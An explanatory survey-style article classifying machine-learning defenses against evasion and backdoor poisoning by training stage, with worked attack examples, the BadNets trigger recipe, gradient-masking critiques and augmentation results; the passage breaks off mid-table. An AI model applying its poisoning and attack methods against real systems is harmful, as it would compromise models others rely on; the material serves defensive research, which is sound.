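# Machine-learning defenses classified by pipeline stage: before, during and after training

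## The two attacks, the training pipeline and how defenses are measured

A machine-learning model learns its behavior from examples, so anyone who can tamper with those examples, or with the inputs the model receives later, has a way to make it fail. Two such attacks dominate the research. In evasion, the attacker alters an input, usually slightly, so that the trained model misclassifies it. In poisoning, the attacker adds or alters training examples, so the model is already compromised when it goes into service. Researchers have proposed many defenses against both attacks, and one way to sort them is by when they act. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, divide defenses into those that act before, during and after training.

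### From pictures to predictions

Duddu and colleagues train one small classifier in their experiments on pictures of clothing. The dataset has 70,000 grayscale pictures, each 28 by 28 pixels and labeled as one of ten types. They use 60,000 for training and keep the other 10,000 as a test set, to measure fairly how well the model does on new pictures.

The model itself is a function *f* with a large number of adjustable parameters, or weights, written θ. It takes in 784 pixel values and puts out ten scores, and the highest score is its prediction. Training sets the weights. At each step the training program computes a loss, a number that grows as the model gives the correct label less probability (the usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of that probability). It then computes the gradient of the loss, meaning the direction in which a change of weights would raise the loss fastest,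 and moves the weights a little the opposite way:

θ ← θ − α ∇L(θ)

The learning rate α sets the step size. After many passes through the 60,000 pictures, the weights stay fixed and the model answers queries about unlabeled pictures.

A defender can act at three points along this path. A before-training defense cleans or enlarges the set of pictures before the first training step. A during-training defense changes the training procedure, for instance the loss. An after-training defense works on the finished model or on its inputs or outputs. Papers usually call these stages pre-, in- and post-training, but this "pre-training" is unrelated to the pretraining of language models. The three stages and two attacks form a grid of six cells, though some defenses don't fit neatly into one cell.

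### Evasion

Training holds the data still and moves the weights to lower the loss. Evasion does the reverse: it holds the weights still and moves the input to raise the loss. Given an input x with true label y, the attacker looks for the change δ that solves

maximize L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here ε is the perturbation budget, and the bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of a change. *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) lists three common norms. L0 counts the altered pixels, L2 is the straight-line distance, and L∞ is the largest change to any pixel. A budget is hard to interpret without knowing the norm. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an L∞ budget of 0.031 lets the attacker shift every pixel by up to about 8 of its 256 levels.

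A classifier with two inputs can illustrate the attack. Its weights are (2, −1), and it outputs +1 when the weighted sum is positive and −1 when it is negative. The input (0.4, 0.2), whose true label is +1, scores 2 × 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the classifier labels it correctly. Suppose an attacker can change each coordinate by up to 0.25. To lower the score as much as possible, the attacker subtracts 0.25 from the first coordinate, which has a positive weight, and adds 0.25 to the second, which has a negative weight. The result is (0.15, 0.45), which scores 0.30 − 0.45 = −0.15, so the classifier incorrectly outputs −1.

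The score fell by 0.75, which is the budget times the sum of the absolute weights, 0.25 × (2 + 1). The same formula holds for any linear classifier, and it explains why images are so easy to attack. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that the budget per pixel stays the same however many pixels there are, while the possible fall in the score grows with the number of pixels. With 784 pixels, hundreds of small changes in the worst direction add up to a large fall in the score. Random noise of the same size does far less harm, because its effects mostly cancel. The paper's linear model, which told handwritten 3s from 7s, had an error rate of 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% at a budget of 0.25. People can still read the altered digits easily.

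A neural network isn't linear, so the worst change to an input has no exact formula, but the gradient of the loss is a good local guide to it. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues changes every pixel by ε in one step, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and brings the input back within the perturbation budget after each one. PGD is the field's standard attack, and defenders use it too. Adversarial training uses PGD to find changes to the inputs that raise the loss, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed inputs.

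Evasion is older than deep learning. Serban and colleagues recount that researchers were fooling linear spam filters in 2004 by changing the text of emails, sometimes extensively. A decade later, people were surprised by how small a change was enough. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" for images that are misclassified after imperceptible changes. It also reported that examples made for one network often fooled another with a different number of layers, or one trained on different data, which is a bigger problem for defenders.

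### Poisoning and backdoors

An attacker who poisons data adds examples to the training set or modifies some of the existing ones. If the aim is only to make the model worse, its owner has a decent chance of noticing, because accuracy on the test set drops. A backdoor is harder to notice because the model behaves normally until an input contains the trigger, a pattern the attacker chose. The model then returns the attacker's chosen label.

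The standard backdoor recipe comes from Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*. In the version that Duddu and colleagues use, the attacker picks 10% of the training images, puts a white patch of 5 by 5 pixels on each, and changes their labels to the target class. Training then runs as usual. The backdoor forms because the patch predicts the target label better than any sleeve or collar does, so a model that minimizes its loss will learn to use it. Gu and colleagues found that some first-layer filters in a network for handwritten digits responded only to the trigger.

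That digit network used a trigger of a few bright pixels in one corner. It misclassified 0.48% of clean digits, against 0.50% for an honestly trained network, so a test on clean data would not have exposed the backdoor. It gave the attacker's label to more than 99% of digits with the trigger. In a second experiment, the trigger was the size of a sticky note, and the backdoored detectors classified over 90% of stop signs with the trigger as speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues then stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and a backdoored detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

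Their attacker was a dishonest contractor who ran the entire training job and sometimes had to adjust its settings to get the poisoned network to train properly. Someone who only supplies data has less control over training. Both kinds of attacker must plant the pattern in the training data and later show it to the working model, as NIST (2025), the US standards institute, stresses in its taxonomy of attacks.

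Many papers call poisoned examples outliers, and call defenses against them outlier removal or outlier robustness. The word fits the recipe above because a patched boot labeled "shirt" has little in common with real shirts. The difference is often easier to see in the network's internal activations than in the raw pixels. *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) describes two detectors that use this difference. One splits the activations for each class into two clusters and checks how cleanly they separate. The other scores each example by how far it lies along the directions in which the activations of its class vary most, then discards the examples with the highest scores.

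A poisoned example need not be rare or odd, though the word "outlier" suggests both. Suppose the attacker patches 6,000 of the 60,000 clothing pictures, drawn evenly from ten equal classes, and relabels them all as shirts. The shirt class then holds 5,400 untouched shirts and 6,000 patched pictures, so a filter that discards the minority would throw out the untouched shirts. In clean-label poisoning, another entry in the NIST taxonomy, the attacker has no control over the labels, so there is no wrong label to find. Duddu and colleagues mention a related case among data watermarks, which a data owner plants to reveal unauthorized training. Some of these watermarks are slight perturbations, much like adversarial examples. They behaved as "relatively inliers", and a training method that reduces the influence of unusual examples failed to suppress them.

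### Three measures

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model labels correctly:

clean accuracy = (number of test pairs (x, y) with f(x) = y) / (number of test pairs)

Robust accuracy is the same fraction after an attacker has altered each test input within a stated budget. Attack success rate, which is used for backdoor attacks, is the share of inputs carrying the trigger that get the attacker's label, so a lower rate is better for the defender. With no defense in place, Duddu and colleagues measured 90.97% clean accuracy on the clothing pictures, 7.96% robust accuracy (random guessing would get 10%) and a 99.95% attack success rate.

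If the attack success rate includes test images that already belong to the target class, a ten-class model without a backdoor will still score around 10%. A rate near 10% can therefore mean that the backdoor is gone.

Robust accuracy is usually reported beside clean accuracy, but *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) points out that it is very sensitive to how the tester sets up the attack. Unlike clean accuracy, which is a count of correct predictions, robust accuracy depends on a search for adversarial examples. When the search finds nothing, either no adversarial example exists within the budget or the attack was too weak to find it. Any figure obtained by attacking a model is therefore an upper bound on its true robust accuracy.

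### What the attacker knows, and how weak tests flatter a defense

How well the search works depends partly on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the architecture and weights, and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing and can at most send queries and read the answers, or build adversarial examples on a substitute model and hope they also work on the target. Real attackers are more often black-box, but defenders test against white-box attacks to measure the worst case.

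Even with full access to the weights, an attacker doesn't adequately test a defense by running a standard attack that ignores it. An attacker designs an adaptive attack after the defense is complete, with full knowledge of how it works. The need for such attacks became obvious when *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on gradient masking, which deprives the attacker of a useful gradient but doesn't remove the adversarial examples. The paper's new attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

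Thermometer encoding, one of the seven, replaces each pixel value with a row of bits, so that 0.66 on a ten-level scale becomes 1111110000. A small change in the pixel usually flips no bits, so the gradient through the encoding is useless. Its creators built a special attack to get around this and still measured 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small color photographs, at a budget of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues kept the encoding when computing the model's answer but replaced it with a smooth ramp when computing the gradient. Accuracy fell to 0% at the same budget and 1% at half of it, so the encoded model was about as easy to fool as an ordinary one.

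Other defenses hide the gradient behind randomness, which an attacker can average out over many draws, or behind long chains of computation in which the gradient shrinks to nothing or blows up. Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs:

- a one-step attack does better than a many-step one;
- a black-box attack does better than a white-box one;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed;
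- a larger budget doesn't help the attacker;
- an unlimited budget fails to bring accuracy down to zero.

Any of these signs of gradient obfuscation should worry a defender, but their absence is weaker evidence of robustness than people hoped. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected to the habit of treating the checklist as a test that a defense can pass, in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*.

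By 2020 nearly every new defense came with some adaptive evaluation, but this didn't help much. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all thirteen published defenses they tested, using well-known tools. Often the original testers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one. Sometimes they had maximized a loss that could be highest at a correctly classified input, so even a perfect search could have failed to find a misclassified one.

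Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack, which is designed to remove the tester's choices from the evaluation. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Two are versions of PGD that halve their step size when progress stalls. One of these uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a loss that stays the same when all the model's scores are multiplied by a constant. This matters because a very confident model can have a cross-entropy gradient so small that a computer rounds it to zero. On one published model, dividing the scores by a constant, which changes no prediction, was enough to make PGD work again. The third attack, FAB, is also white-box. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only queries, so hiding the gradient does not protect against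 it.

Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers reported for all but two of more than 50 published models, and the drop was over ten points for 13 of them. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), AutoAttack remains the standard tool of RobustBench, the field's reference benchmark. It is a fixed set of attacks, not tailored to any particular defense, and Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimum test for new defenses.

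Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", but the work has since been partly automated. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested language-model agents on this task, and the strongest combination broke 37% of real research defenses without human help, and 87% of simpler ones written as exercises. The older problems with evaluation also remain. *Auto-ART* (2026), a synthesis of the literature, still rates reliable evaluation as "contested and evolving", and cites work that found gradient masking even in some settings of TRADES, a well-established form of adversarial training.

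## How defenses are sorted by stage, and where the sorting is unclear

Duddu and colleagues sort defenses into stages by what they modify: the training data, the training configuration, or the trained model's inputs or outputs while it answers queries. For each of the six cells in the grid, they note which way clean accuracy moves compared with an undefended model.

| | Before training | During training | After training |
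|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Data augmentation (accuracy rises) | Adversarial training (falls) | Input processing (falls, or stays the same if the processing is slight) |
| Poisoning | Data sanitization (falls) | Fine-tuning (stays the same) | Pruning (falls) |

Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training pictures, such as crops or blends of two pictures. This makes individual pictures harder to memorize, which usually helps the model on new ones. Input processing cleans each query before it reaches the model, or rejects queries that look adversarial. Data sanitization removes suspicious training examples and retrains the model. This lowers accuracy somewhat because it removes outliers, and memorizing outliers makes the model more accurate. Fine-tuning continues training for a while on clean data so that the poisoned examples lose their influence. Pruning deletes parameters that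 react differently to poisoned and clean inputs.

The accuracy directions come mainly from papers that Duddu and colleagues cite. Their own experiments cover only three of the six cells: adversarial training, fine-tuning and pruning. They dropped input processing and sanitization because earlier work had found them not to be robust, and augmentation because it didn't work on their datasets. "Stays the same" is slightly too favorable for fine-tuning, which lowered clean accuracy in their experiments from 90.97% to 89.38% on the clothing pictures and from 80.28% to 79.02% on a set of face photographs.

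Pruning is classified as an after-training defense, but that column's definition covers only defenses that act on the model's inputs or outputs. Pruning deletes weights, so it changes the model itself. It fits nowhere in the grid unless the definition also covers changes to the finished model.

### Where the three stages came from

The narrow definition makes more sense in research on fairness, which studies whether models treat demographic groups equally. Post-processing methods in this field do work on outputs, for instance by setting a different decision threshold for each group. *The Impact of Data Preparation on the Fairness of Software Systems* (2019) describes pre-processing methods, which change the training data, in-processing methods, which add constraints to the objective, and post-processing methods, which change the predictions directly. It cites earlier work for this division.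 Two surveys, *Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) and *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020), use the same three groups, and *(Un)fair devices* (2023) calls them a "widely accepted framework".

Duddu and colleagues probably took the division into three stages at least partly from fairness research. They credit two earlier papers with the idea of avoiding conflicts by placing defenses in different stages, and one of these, by Yaghini and colleagues, is about models that are both fair and private. They also cite the published version of *Algorithmic Fairness*, and their own list of fairness defenses (fair data, regularization, calibration) has the same three parts. But they never say that the three stages come from fairness research, so the evidence is circumstantial.

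Wu and colleagues seem more likely to have developed their classification in parallel. Their survey starts from the life cycle of a machine-learning system and the attacks possible at each point, and divides the life cycle into five stages.

### Schemes that draw the lines elsewhere

Wu and colleagues describe each stage by what the defender controls. Before training, the defender controls the data and chooses the model architecture. During training, the defender controls the whole procedure. After training, the defender has only a finished model that may contain a backdoor, and perhaps a small clean dataset. At deployment, the defender has a compressed copy of the model running on a device. At inference, the defender controls only the incoming queries.

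The deployment stage is there because the survey covers a third attack, in which someone flips bits in the stored weights. Without it, four stages remain, and they are close to the four that Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026) use in *Landseer*. They were building software that chains defenses together automatically, so they needed to know exactly what each defense takes in and puts out:

- before training, a dataset goes in and a dataset comes out;
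- during training, a dataset and an architecture go in and a trained model comes out;
- after training, a trained model and a dataset go in and a modified model comes out;
- at deployment, a model and a dataset go in and a dataset comes out.

In Wu and colleagues' scheme, "deployment" concerns weights stored on a device, while in Sharma and colleagues' scheme it covers filtering queries and adjusting predictions.

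| Method | Duddu and colleagues | Wu and colleagues | Sharma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing suspicious training examples | Before | Before | Before |
| Adversarial training | During | During | During |
| Fine-tuning a backdoored model | During | After | After |
| Pruning | After | After | After |
| Cleaning queries | After | Inference | Deployment |

Both longer schemes put changing a finished model and cleaning its queries in separate stages, whereas Duddu and colleagues put them in one. The survey by Wu and colleagues also includes defenses that the six cells leave out. Some screen queries for backdoor triggers. STRIP, for example, lays other images over a query and checks how much the prediction varies. It varies a lot for an ordinary image, while a trigger tends to keep forcing the same label. Other defenses search for network architectures that are harder to fool.

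An advantage of an input-output test is that a program can check it. One outlier detector returned only a zero or a one for each training example. Sharma and colleagues had to add a step that deletes the flagged examples so that the detector returns a dataset, as a before-training defense should.

Even so, some of Sharma and colleagues' own placements are odd. Their before-training stage includes methods for choosing an architecture, although an architecture isn't a dataset. It also includes Parseval networks, which constrain the weight matrices throughout training. They place MagNet after training, while Wu and colleagues place it at inference. MagNet passes each query through an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce clean images, and doesn't change the classifier's weights. Perhaps Sharma and colleagues counted the autoencoder and the classifier together as one modified model. The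 input-output test allows that, but it would also allow almost any filter to be counted as part of the model.

*New Emerged Security and Privacy of Pre-trained Model* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) sorts defenses first by whether they change the input, the model or neither, rather than by stage. This also separates pruning from query cleaning. The NIST taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts by attack instead and discusses each attack together with its mitigations.

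### Data that changes while the model trains

Most training programs augment data during training, although augmentation seems to belong before it. Duddu and colleagues place mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, in the before-training column. In practice, the program draws new random pairs for every batch and doesn't store an enlarged dataset. Sharma and colleagues use random crops and flips in their undefended baseline model and list them with the training settings. Wu and colleagues discuss augmentation designed for adversarial training under the training stage.

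One way to sort a defense is to check whether the defender could write all the altered data to disk before the first training step. This is possible with random crops and flips, because the random choices don't depend on the weights. The baseline of Sharma and colleagues trains for 200 passes over CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, so the disk would need to hold 10 million altered images. Storing them would be wasteful, but training on them in the same order would produce the same model. It is therefore reasonable to call this a before-training defense, even if the program alters the images during training.

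Adversarial training fails this test because it alters the pictures based on the model's current weights, which change at every step. People often describe it as a kind of augmentation, since it too trains the model on altered pictures. Duddu and colleagues cite the standard paper on it, by Madry and colleagues, under adversarial training in their main text and under data augmentation in their appendix.

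The earlier linear classifier, with weights (2, −1), got the input (0.4, 0.2) right and its altered version (0.15, 0.45) wrong. If training moves the weights to (2, 1), the original input scores 1.0 and the stored adversarial example scores 0.30 + 0.45 = 0.75, a drop of only 0.25. An attack on the new weights would subtract 0.25 from both coordinates and lower the score by 0.75, to 0.25. A defender who computed every adversarial example in advance would therefore soon be training against attacks on outdated weights.

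Some data filters need a trained model before they can start. The spectral signatures detector, for instance, scores examples along the directions in which a class's activations vary most, and those activations have to come from a model already trained on the poisoned data. The defender then filters the data and trains again. Duddu et al. and Wu et al. both place this detector before training, which here means before the second training run.

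Anti-backdoor learning relies on triggers being easy to learn, which makes the loss on poisoned examples drop unusually fast in the first few passes over the data. The method flags the examples with the lowest loss and, later in the same run, trains the model to unlearn them. Wu and colleagues classify the flagging step as a before-training defense and the complete method as a during-training defense.

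### Repairs to a finished model

The most consequential difference between the schemes is where they place fine-tuning. In the version that Duddu and colleagues test, the defender takes a finished model with a backdoor and retrains its last layers on a random tenth of the training data, with no poisoned examples in it. The after-training label that Wu and colleagues and Sharma and colleagues give fine-tuning seems the better one, because the defender needs no access to the original training run. Someone who downloaded the model and had some clean pictures could fine-tune it. The argument for calling it a during-training defense is that it uses a loss and gradient steps.

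Classing fine-tuning as a during-training defense affected which experiments Duddu and colleagues ran. They left out ten pairs of defenses, including adversarial training with fine-tuning, because both defenses in each pair act during training. They explain that running two such defenses one after the other isn't a standard way to apply them. But fine-tuning normally follows an earlier training run. If they had classed it as an after-training defense, this pair would have qualified for testing.

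One method in their fine-tuning cell, the neural polarizer, doesn't retrain the original weights. As Wu and colleagues describe it, the method inserts a small linear layer into a backdoored model and trains only that layer. Distillation, which trains a new network to imitate the outputs of an existing one, is also hard to place because it starts from a finished model but produces a newly trained one. Duddu and colleagues list distillation as a during-training defense against poisoning, while Sharma and colleagues list it as a post-training defense against evasion.

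Duddu and colleagues also classify two pruning methods inconsistently. Their main text places both after training, but their appendix places them during training, under fine-tuning. This is understandable for fine-pruning, which prunes a network and then fine-tunes it. It is harder to explain for adversarial neuron pruning, because finding and masking neurons that are unusually sensitive to adversarial changes would ordinarily be considered pruning.

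The before-training cell for poisoning also has two names, "data sanitization" in the main text and "data augmentation" in the appendix. The appendix cites "Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff", which has both ideas in its title. However, removing suspicious examples requires finding the poisoned pictures, while strongly augmenting all examples can weaken a trigger without anyone knowing which pictures carry it. The appendix also marks the whole cell as lowering clean accuracy, which conflicts with "Without an Accuracy Tradeoff" in that title.

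### Methods that need more than one stage

Randomized smoothing changes how a model answers queries by adding random noise to many copies of an input and taking a vote among the predictions. It usually changes training too, because an ordinary classifier performs poorly on noisy images. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge both changes and put the method in the during-training column, next to adversarial training. A variant called denoised smoothing, which Wu and colleagues list at inference, places a separate noise-removing network in front of an existing classifier. It offers the same kind of guarantee without requiring the defender to retrain the classifier.

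Sharma and colleagues use the term cross-stage coupling for methods that nominally act at one stage but determine what happens at another. Their example is adversarial contrastive pretraining, which produces a partly trained network and requires particular choices in the training that follows. They say such methods span the before-training and during-training stages.

Part of the difficulty is the word "pre-training", which in this method means a first round of training that produces a network. By the input-output test of Sharma and colleagues, the whole method belongs to the training stage. The coupling between the two rounds is still a practical problem, because a defender who adopts the first can't freely choose a different defense for the second.

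### What the stage settles by definition

Once a defense is clearly assigned to a stage, we can infer some practical requirements without any experiment, mainly what access the defender needs. A before-training defense requires the ability to change the training data, and *Fairness in Recommendation* (2022) notes that this must be both technically possible and legally allowed. A during-training defense requires control of the training run. After training, the access needed depends on the kind of defense. Pruning requires access to the weights, while a query filter can work in front of a model that the defender reaches only over the internet. This difference is the best reason to split the third stage in two, as Wu and colleagues and Sharma and colleagues do.

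The stage also matters when a defender changes a setting, because they must rerun everything from that point onward. When two chains of defenses begin with the same steps, Sharma and colleagues' software computes those steps once and reuses the stored result. Duddu and colleagues could apply all 19 pruning thresholds they tried, from 0.6 to 1.5 in steps of 0.05, to the same trained model, whereas trying 19 thresholds for a data filter would have meant training 19 models.

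This is only a minimum, though, because it accounts for which steps to repeat but not how long each one takes. A filter based on activations needs an extra training run before it can remove anything, and adversarial training makes the training run itself much slower.

Experiments are needed to determine how well a defense works, how it affects clean accuracy and whether it is compatible with other defenses. Of the two before-training cells in the grid, one is marked as raising clean accuracy and the other as lowering it, so a defense's stage may not predict its effect on accuracy.

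Fairness researchers have had longer to test claims of this kind, and their results are mixed. *Algorithmic Fairness* says post-processing typically gives inferior results because it comes so late, while *Fairness in Recommendation* says it can achieve relatively good performance and fairness. *Algorithmic Fairness* also describes a preliminary benchmark in which in-processing beat pre-processing in several cases but not in others. Pre-processing could do better when the data contained very few members of a disadvantaged group.

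## Changing the training data before training

Before training starts, a defender can augment the data with altered examples or remove suspicious ones. Defenders usually add examples to counter evasion and remove them to counter poisoning, though some researchers have also tried augmentation against poisoning.

### Mixup, Cutout and CutMix

Mixup takes two training pictures, x₁ and x₂, and blends the pictures and their labels in the same proportion:

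x̃ = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂

ỹ = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

Each label is a list of ten numbers, 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose x₁ is a boot, x₂ is a shirt and λ is 0.7. A pixel with the value 0.9 in the boot and 0.2 in the shirt becomes 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. The mixed image looks like a boot with a faint shirt over it, and its label has 0.7 for boot and 0.3 for shirt.

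Cutout blacks out a random square of a picture and leaves the label unchanged. CutMix fills the square with the same region of a second picture and splits the label in proportion to area. To give the second picture a share of 1 − λ, the program cuts a box whose sides are √(1 − λ) times those of the picture. If λ is 0.75 and the pictures are 28 by 28 pixels, the box is 14 by 14, which is a quarter of the picture. If the first picture shows a boot and the second a shirt, the new label is 75% boot and 25% shirt.

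Mixup makes a model's output change more smoothly along the line between two training pictures. An ordinary classifier can give "boot" a probability of 99% for most of the way from a picture of a boot to one of a shirt, then switch abruptly. Mixup penalizes this, because for a blend of 70% boot and 30% shirt, the loss is lowest when the model gives "boot" a probability of 70%. This also makes small regions where the model predicts a wrong class less likely to remain along that line.

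An attacker doesn't have to stay on those lines, though. The line from a boot to a shirt is only one of a huge number of directions in which a 784-pixel picture of a boot can change. Most adversarial changes look like faint noise, not a faint shirt, so mixup training never includes anything similar. Mixup also picks its blends at random, while an attacker searches for the most damaging change available.

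Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how much protection ordinary augmentations give by themselves in *The Power of Many*. They trained the same large network on CIFAR-10 with each augmentation and attacked it with the one-step fast gradient sign method and PGD. The table shows some of their results, in percent.

| Augmentation | Clean accuracy | Robust, one step | Robust, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
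| None | 91.13 | 4.60 | 0.43 |
| Random erasing (similar to Cutout) | 92.07 | 5.59 | 0.80 |
| RandAugment (random rotations, color changes and so on) | 92.60 | 6.37 | 3.72 |
| Mixup | 90.85 | 21.43 | 6.22 |
| CutMix | 90.55 | 23.43 | 4.89 |

Mixup and CutMix seem to give some protection against the one-step attack, but they lose most of it when the attacker takes several steps. On pictures of house numbers, both lowered robust accuracy under PGD, from 9.78% with no augmentation to 5.35% with CutMix and 1.36% with mixup.

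These augmentations take almost no compute. They don't always raise clean accuracy, although Duddu and colleagues' grid lists the effect as "rises". On CIFAR-10, RandAugment raised accuracy by about 1.5 points, while mixup and CutMix lowered it slightly. On CIFAR-100, a similar benchmark with 100 classes, mixup lowered accuracy from 69.84% to 67.17%.

### How much comes from the labels

Mixup changes the labels as well as the pictures, so either change could explain the gain against the one-step attack. Label smoothing softens the labels without changing the pictures. It takes a small share s of the label away from the correct class and divides it equally among the others. With ten classes and s = 0.1, the correct class gets 0.9 and each of the others gets about 0.011. Training on these labels does not push the model toward extreme confidence.

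Wang and colleagues trained with each augmentation twice, once with ordinary labels and once with soft ones. With ordinary labels, mixup's robust accuracy against the one-step attack was 3.91%, which is lower than with no augmentation at all. With soft labels it was 21.14%. RandAugment went from 6.37% to 43.48% when they added soft labels to it. (The CutMix and mixup rows of this comparison end in identical figures, which looks like a copying slip, but the pattern holds across all nine methods.)

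Soft labels explain much of the gain, but not all of it. Label smoothing reached 43.48% with RandAugment but only 16.67% with no augmentation. Wang and colleagues conclude that robustness comes from combining varied augmentations with soft labels, and that no single augmentation contributes much.

I would be careful with the 43.48% because PGD cut it to 22.11%. Soft labels change the shape of the loss that the attacker maximizes, so they may make the gradient less useful to a simple attack without removing the adversarial examples.

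### The Universal Adversarial Augmenter

Adversarial training, which the next section explains, attacks the current model at every training step and is expensive for that reason. Wang and colleagues tried to do the expensive part once, in advance. Their Universal Adversarial Augmenter is a small network, the generator, that takes a picture and puts out a change of at most 0.03 per pixel. They prepare it as follows:

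1. Set up a classifier with random weights and freeze it.
2. Pass the training pictures through the generator, and adjust the generator so that its changes raise the classifier's loss.
3. After one pass over the data, replace the classifier with a new random one.
4. After ten passes, freeze the generator.

The real classifier then trains on pictures that the frozen generator has altered. Each picture gets its own change, but the method is "universal" because the change doesn't depend on which classifier will train on the picture. A defender could therefore save all the altered pictures to disk before training starts, which makes this a before-training defense by the test in the previous section.

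It is surprising that this works, since the generator is trained only on untrained classifiers. The idea is that it can't exploit the quirks of any one model, so it has to find changes that disrupt models in general. Wang and colleagues trained the generator for up to 50 passes and found that too many made the final model worse.

The generator alone reached 25.06% robust accuracy under PGD. The best results came from combining it with random erasing and AugMix, which blends several altered versions of one picture. The table compares two combinations with adversarial training on CIFAR-10, all run on a single graphics card.

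| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust, one step | Robust, PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 78.54% | 48.95% | 68.00% | 10 h 43 min |
| Generator, random erasing and AugMix | 92.29% | 54.62% | 48.83% | 6 h 59 min |
| Generator and RandAugment | 91.36% | 46.93% | 33.61% | 2 h 2 min |

Clean accuracy rises by almost 14 points. Most of the seven hours seems to go to the other augmentations, because the generator with RandAugment takes only two.

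The robust accuracies are harder to believe. Adversarial training scored 68.00% against PGD and 48.95% against the one-step attack, although PGD should be the stronger attack. This is the first of Athalye and colleagues' five warning signs. Wang and colleagues say the high PGD score is expected because the model trained on the same attack, but that can't be the whole explanation, because on CIFAR-100 even the undefended network did better against PGD (5.98%) than against one step (2.81%). That network had no defense that could have hidden its gradient, so the PGD test itself was probably weak. Wang and colleagues also didn't run AutoAttack, which might lower the 48.83% considerably.

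### A contrary case from tables of data

In *Tabular Bench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) found that augmentation alone sometimes beat adversarial training alone. They trained more than 200 models on rows of data such as loan applications, network traffic and web addresses. An attacker has to keep each row consistent, so the hostname in a web address, for example, can't be longer than the whole address. Their test attack combines a gradient search with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best of many random variations, and counts only changes that respect these constraints.

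One study augmented its training data with five generative models and a version of CutMix. The generative models learn the distribution of the real rows and produce new ones, while this version of CutMix builds a new row from half the features of one row and half the features of another in the same class. The phishing dataset has 11,430 web addresses, and each generator added more than 1.1 million artificial ones.

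On this dataset, a network called TabNet had a robust accuracy of 11.0% with ordinary training and 91.8% with adversarial training. It reached 94.8% without adversarial training when the training data included rows from a generator called CTGAN.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because Simonetto and colleagues attacked only phishing addresses, so a model that called every address phishing would have scored 100%. The CTGAN model came fairly close to that. Before any attack, it recognized 99.4% of the phishing addresses, but its overall accuracy was only 69.9%. Since half the addresses are legitimate, it must have flagged about 60% of the legitimate ones as phishing. The adversarially trained TabNet was almost exactly as bad. On the benchmark's intensive-care dataset, some models predicted that every patient would die, which gave them a clean accuracy of 9% and a robust accuracy of 100%.

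A less striking but more convincing result in the same tables is that augmentation alone can roughly match adversarial training on this dataset, at least with the right architecture. TabNet with the tabular CutMix and no adversarial training had 86.0% clean accuracy and 89.3% robust accuracy. The best model with adversarial training alone at a similar clean accuracy, which used a different architecture, had 86.2% and 90.0%. With each of the other four architectures, adversarial training alone did better than augmentation alone by more than 15 points.

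The difference between tables and pictures may come from the number of features. The phishing data has 63 features and 14 constraints, while a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values that an attacker can change freely. A million extra rows can cover much more of the smaller space. This is a guess, and it doesn't explain why one architecture benefits so much more than the rest.

Simonetto and colleagues got their most consistent gains by combining adversarial training with data augmentation. In 16 of 20 combinations of dataset and architecture, adversarial training with some augmentation beat adversarial training alone.

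### Augmentation inside adversarial training

A similar gain took longer to achieve with images. Three earlier papers had tried augmentations such as mixup and Cutout in adversarial training and found no improvement over ordinary random crops. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) showed in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* that augmentation can improve robustness when combined with averaging the model's weights during training.

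Partway through adversarial training, robust accuracy starts to fall on test images while it keeps rising on training images, a problem called robust overfitting. CutMix and mixup prevent the fall but don't raise the peak, so they don't help a defender who stops training at the peak.

Rebuffi and colleagues added weight averaging. Alongside the weights θ, the program keeps a running average θ′ and uses it for the final model:

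θ′ ← τθ′ + (1 − τ)θ

With τ = 0.999, the average covers roughly the last thousand training steps. Averaging works best when those steps produce equally good models that make different mistakes. If robust overfitting has set in, the average includes models that are getting worse, but this doesn't happen with CutMix. Rebuffi and colleagues compared three snapshots from one training run with CutMix. All three had almost the same robust accuracy, but on the 10,000 test pictures, each made about 888 errors that the other two didn't.

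They tested the result at a perturbation budget of 8/255, using a demanding mix of attacks that includes parts of AutoAttack. The models in both columns of the table use adversarial training and weight averaging. Each entry gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

| Network | Random crops | CutMix |
|---|---|---|
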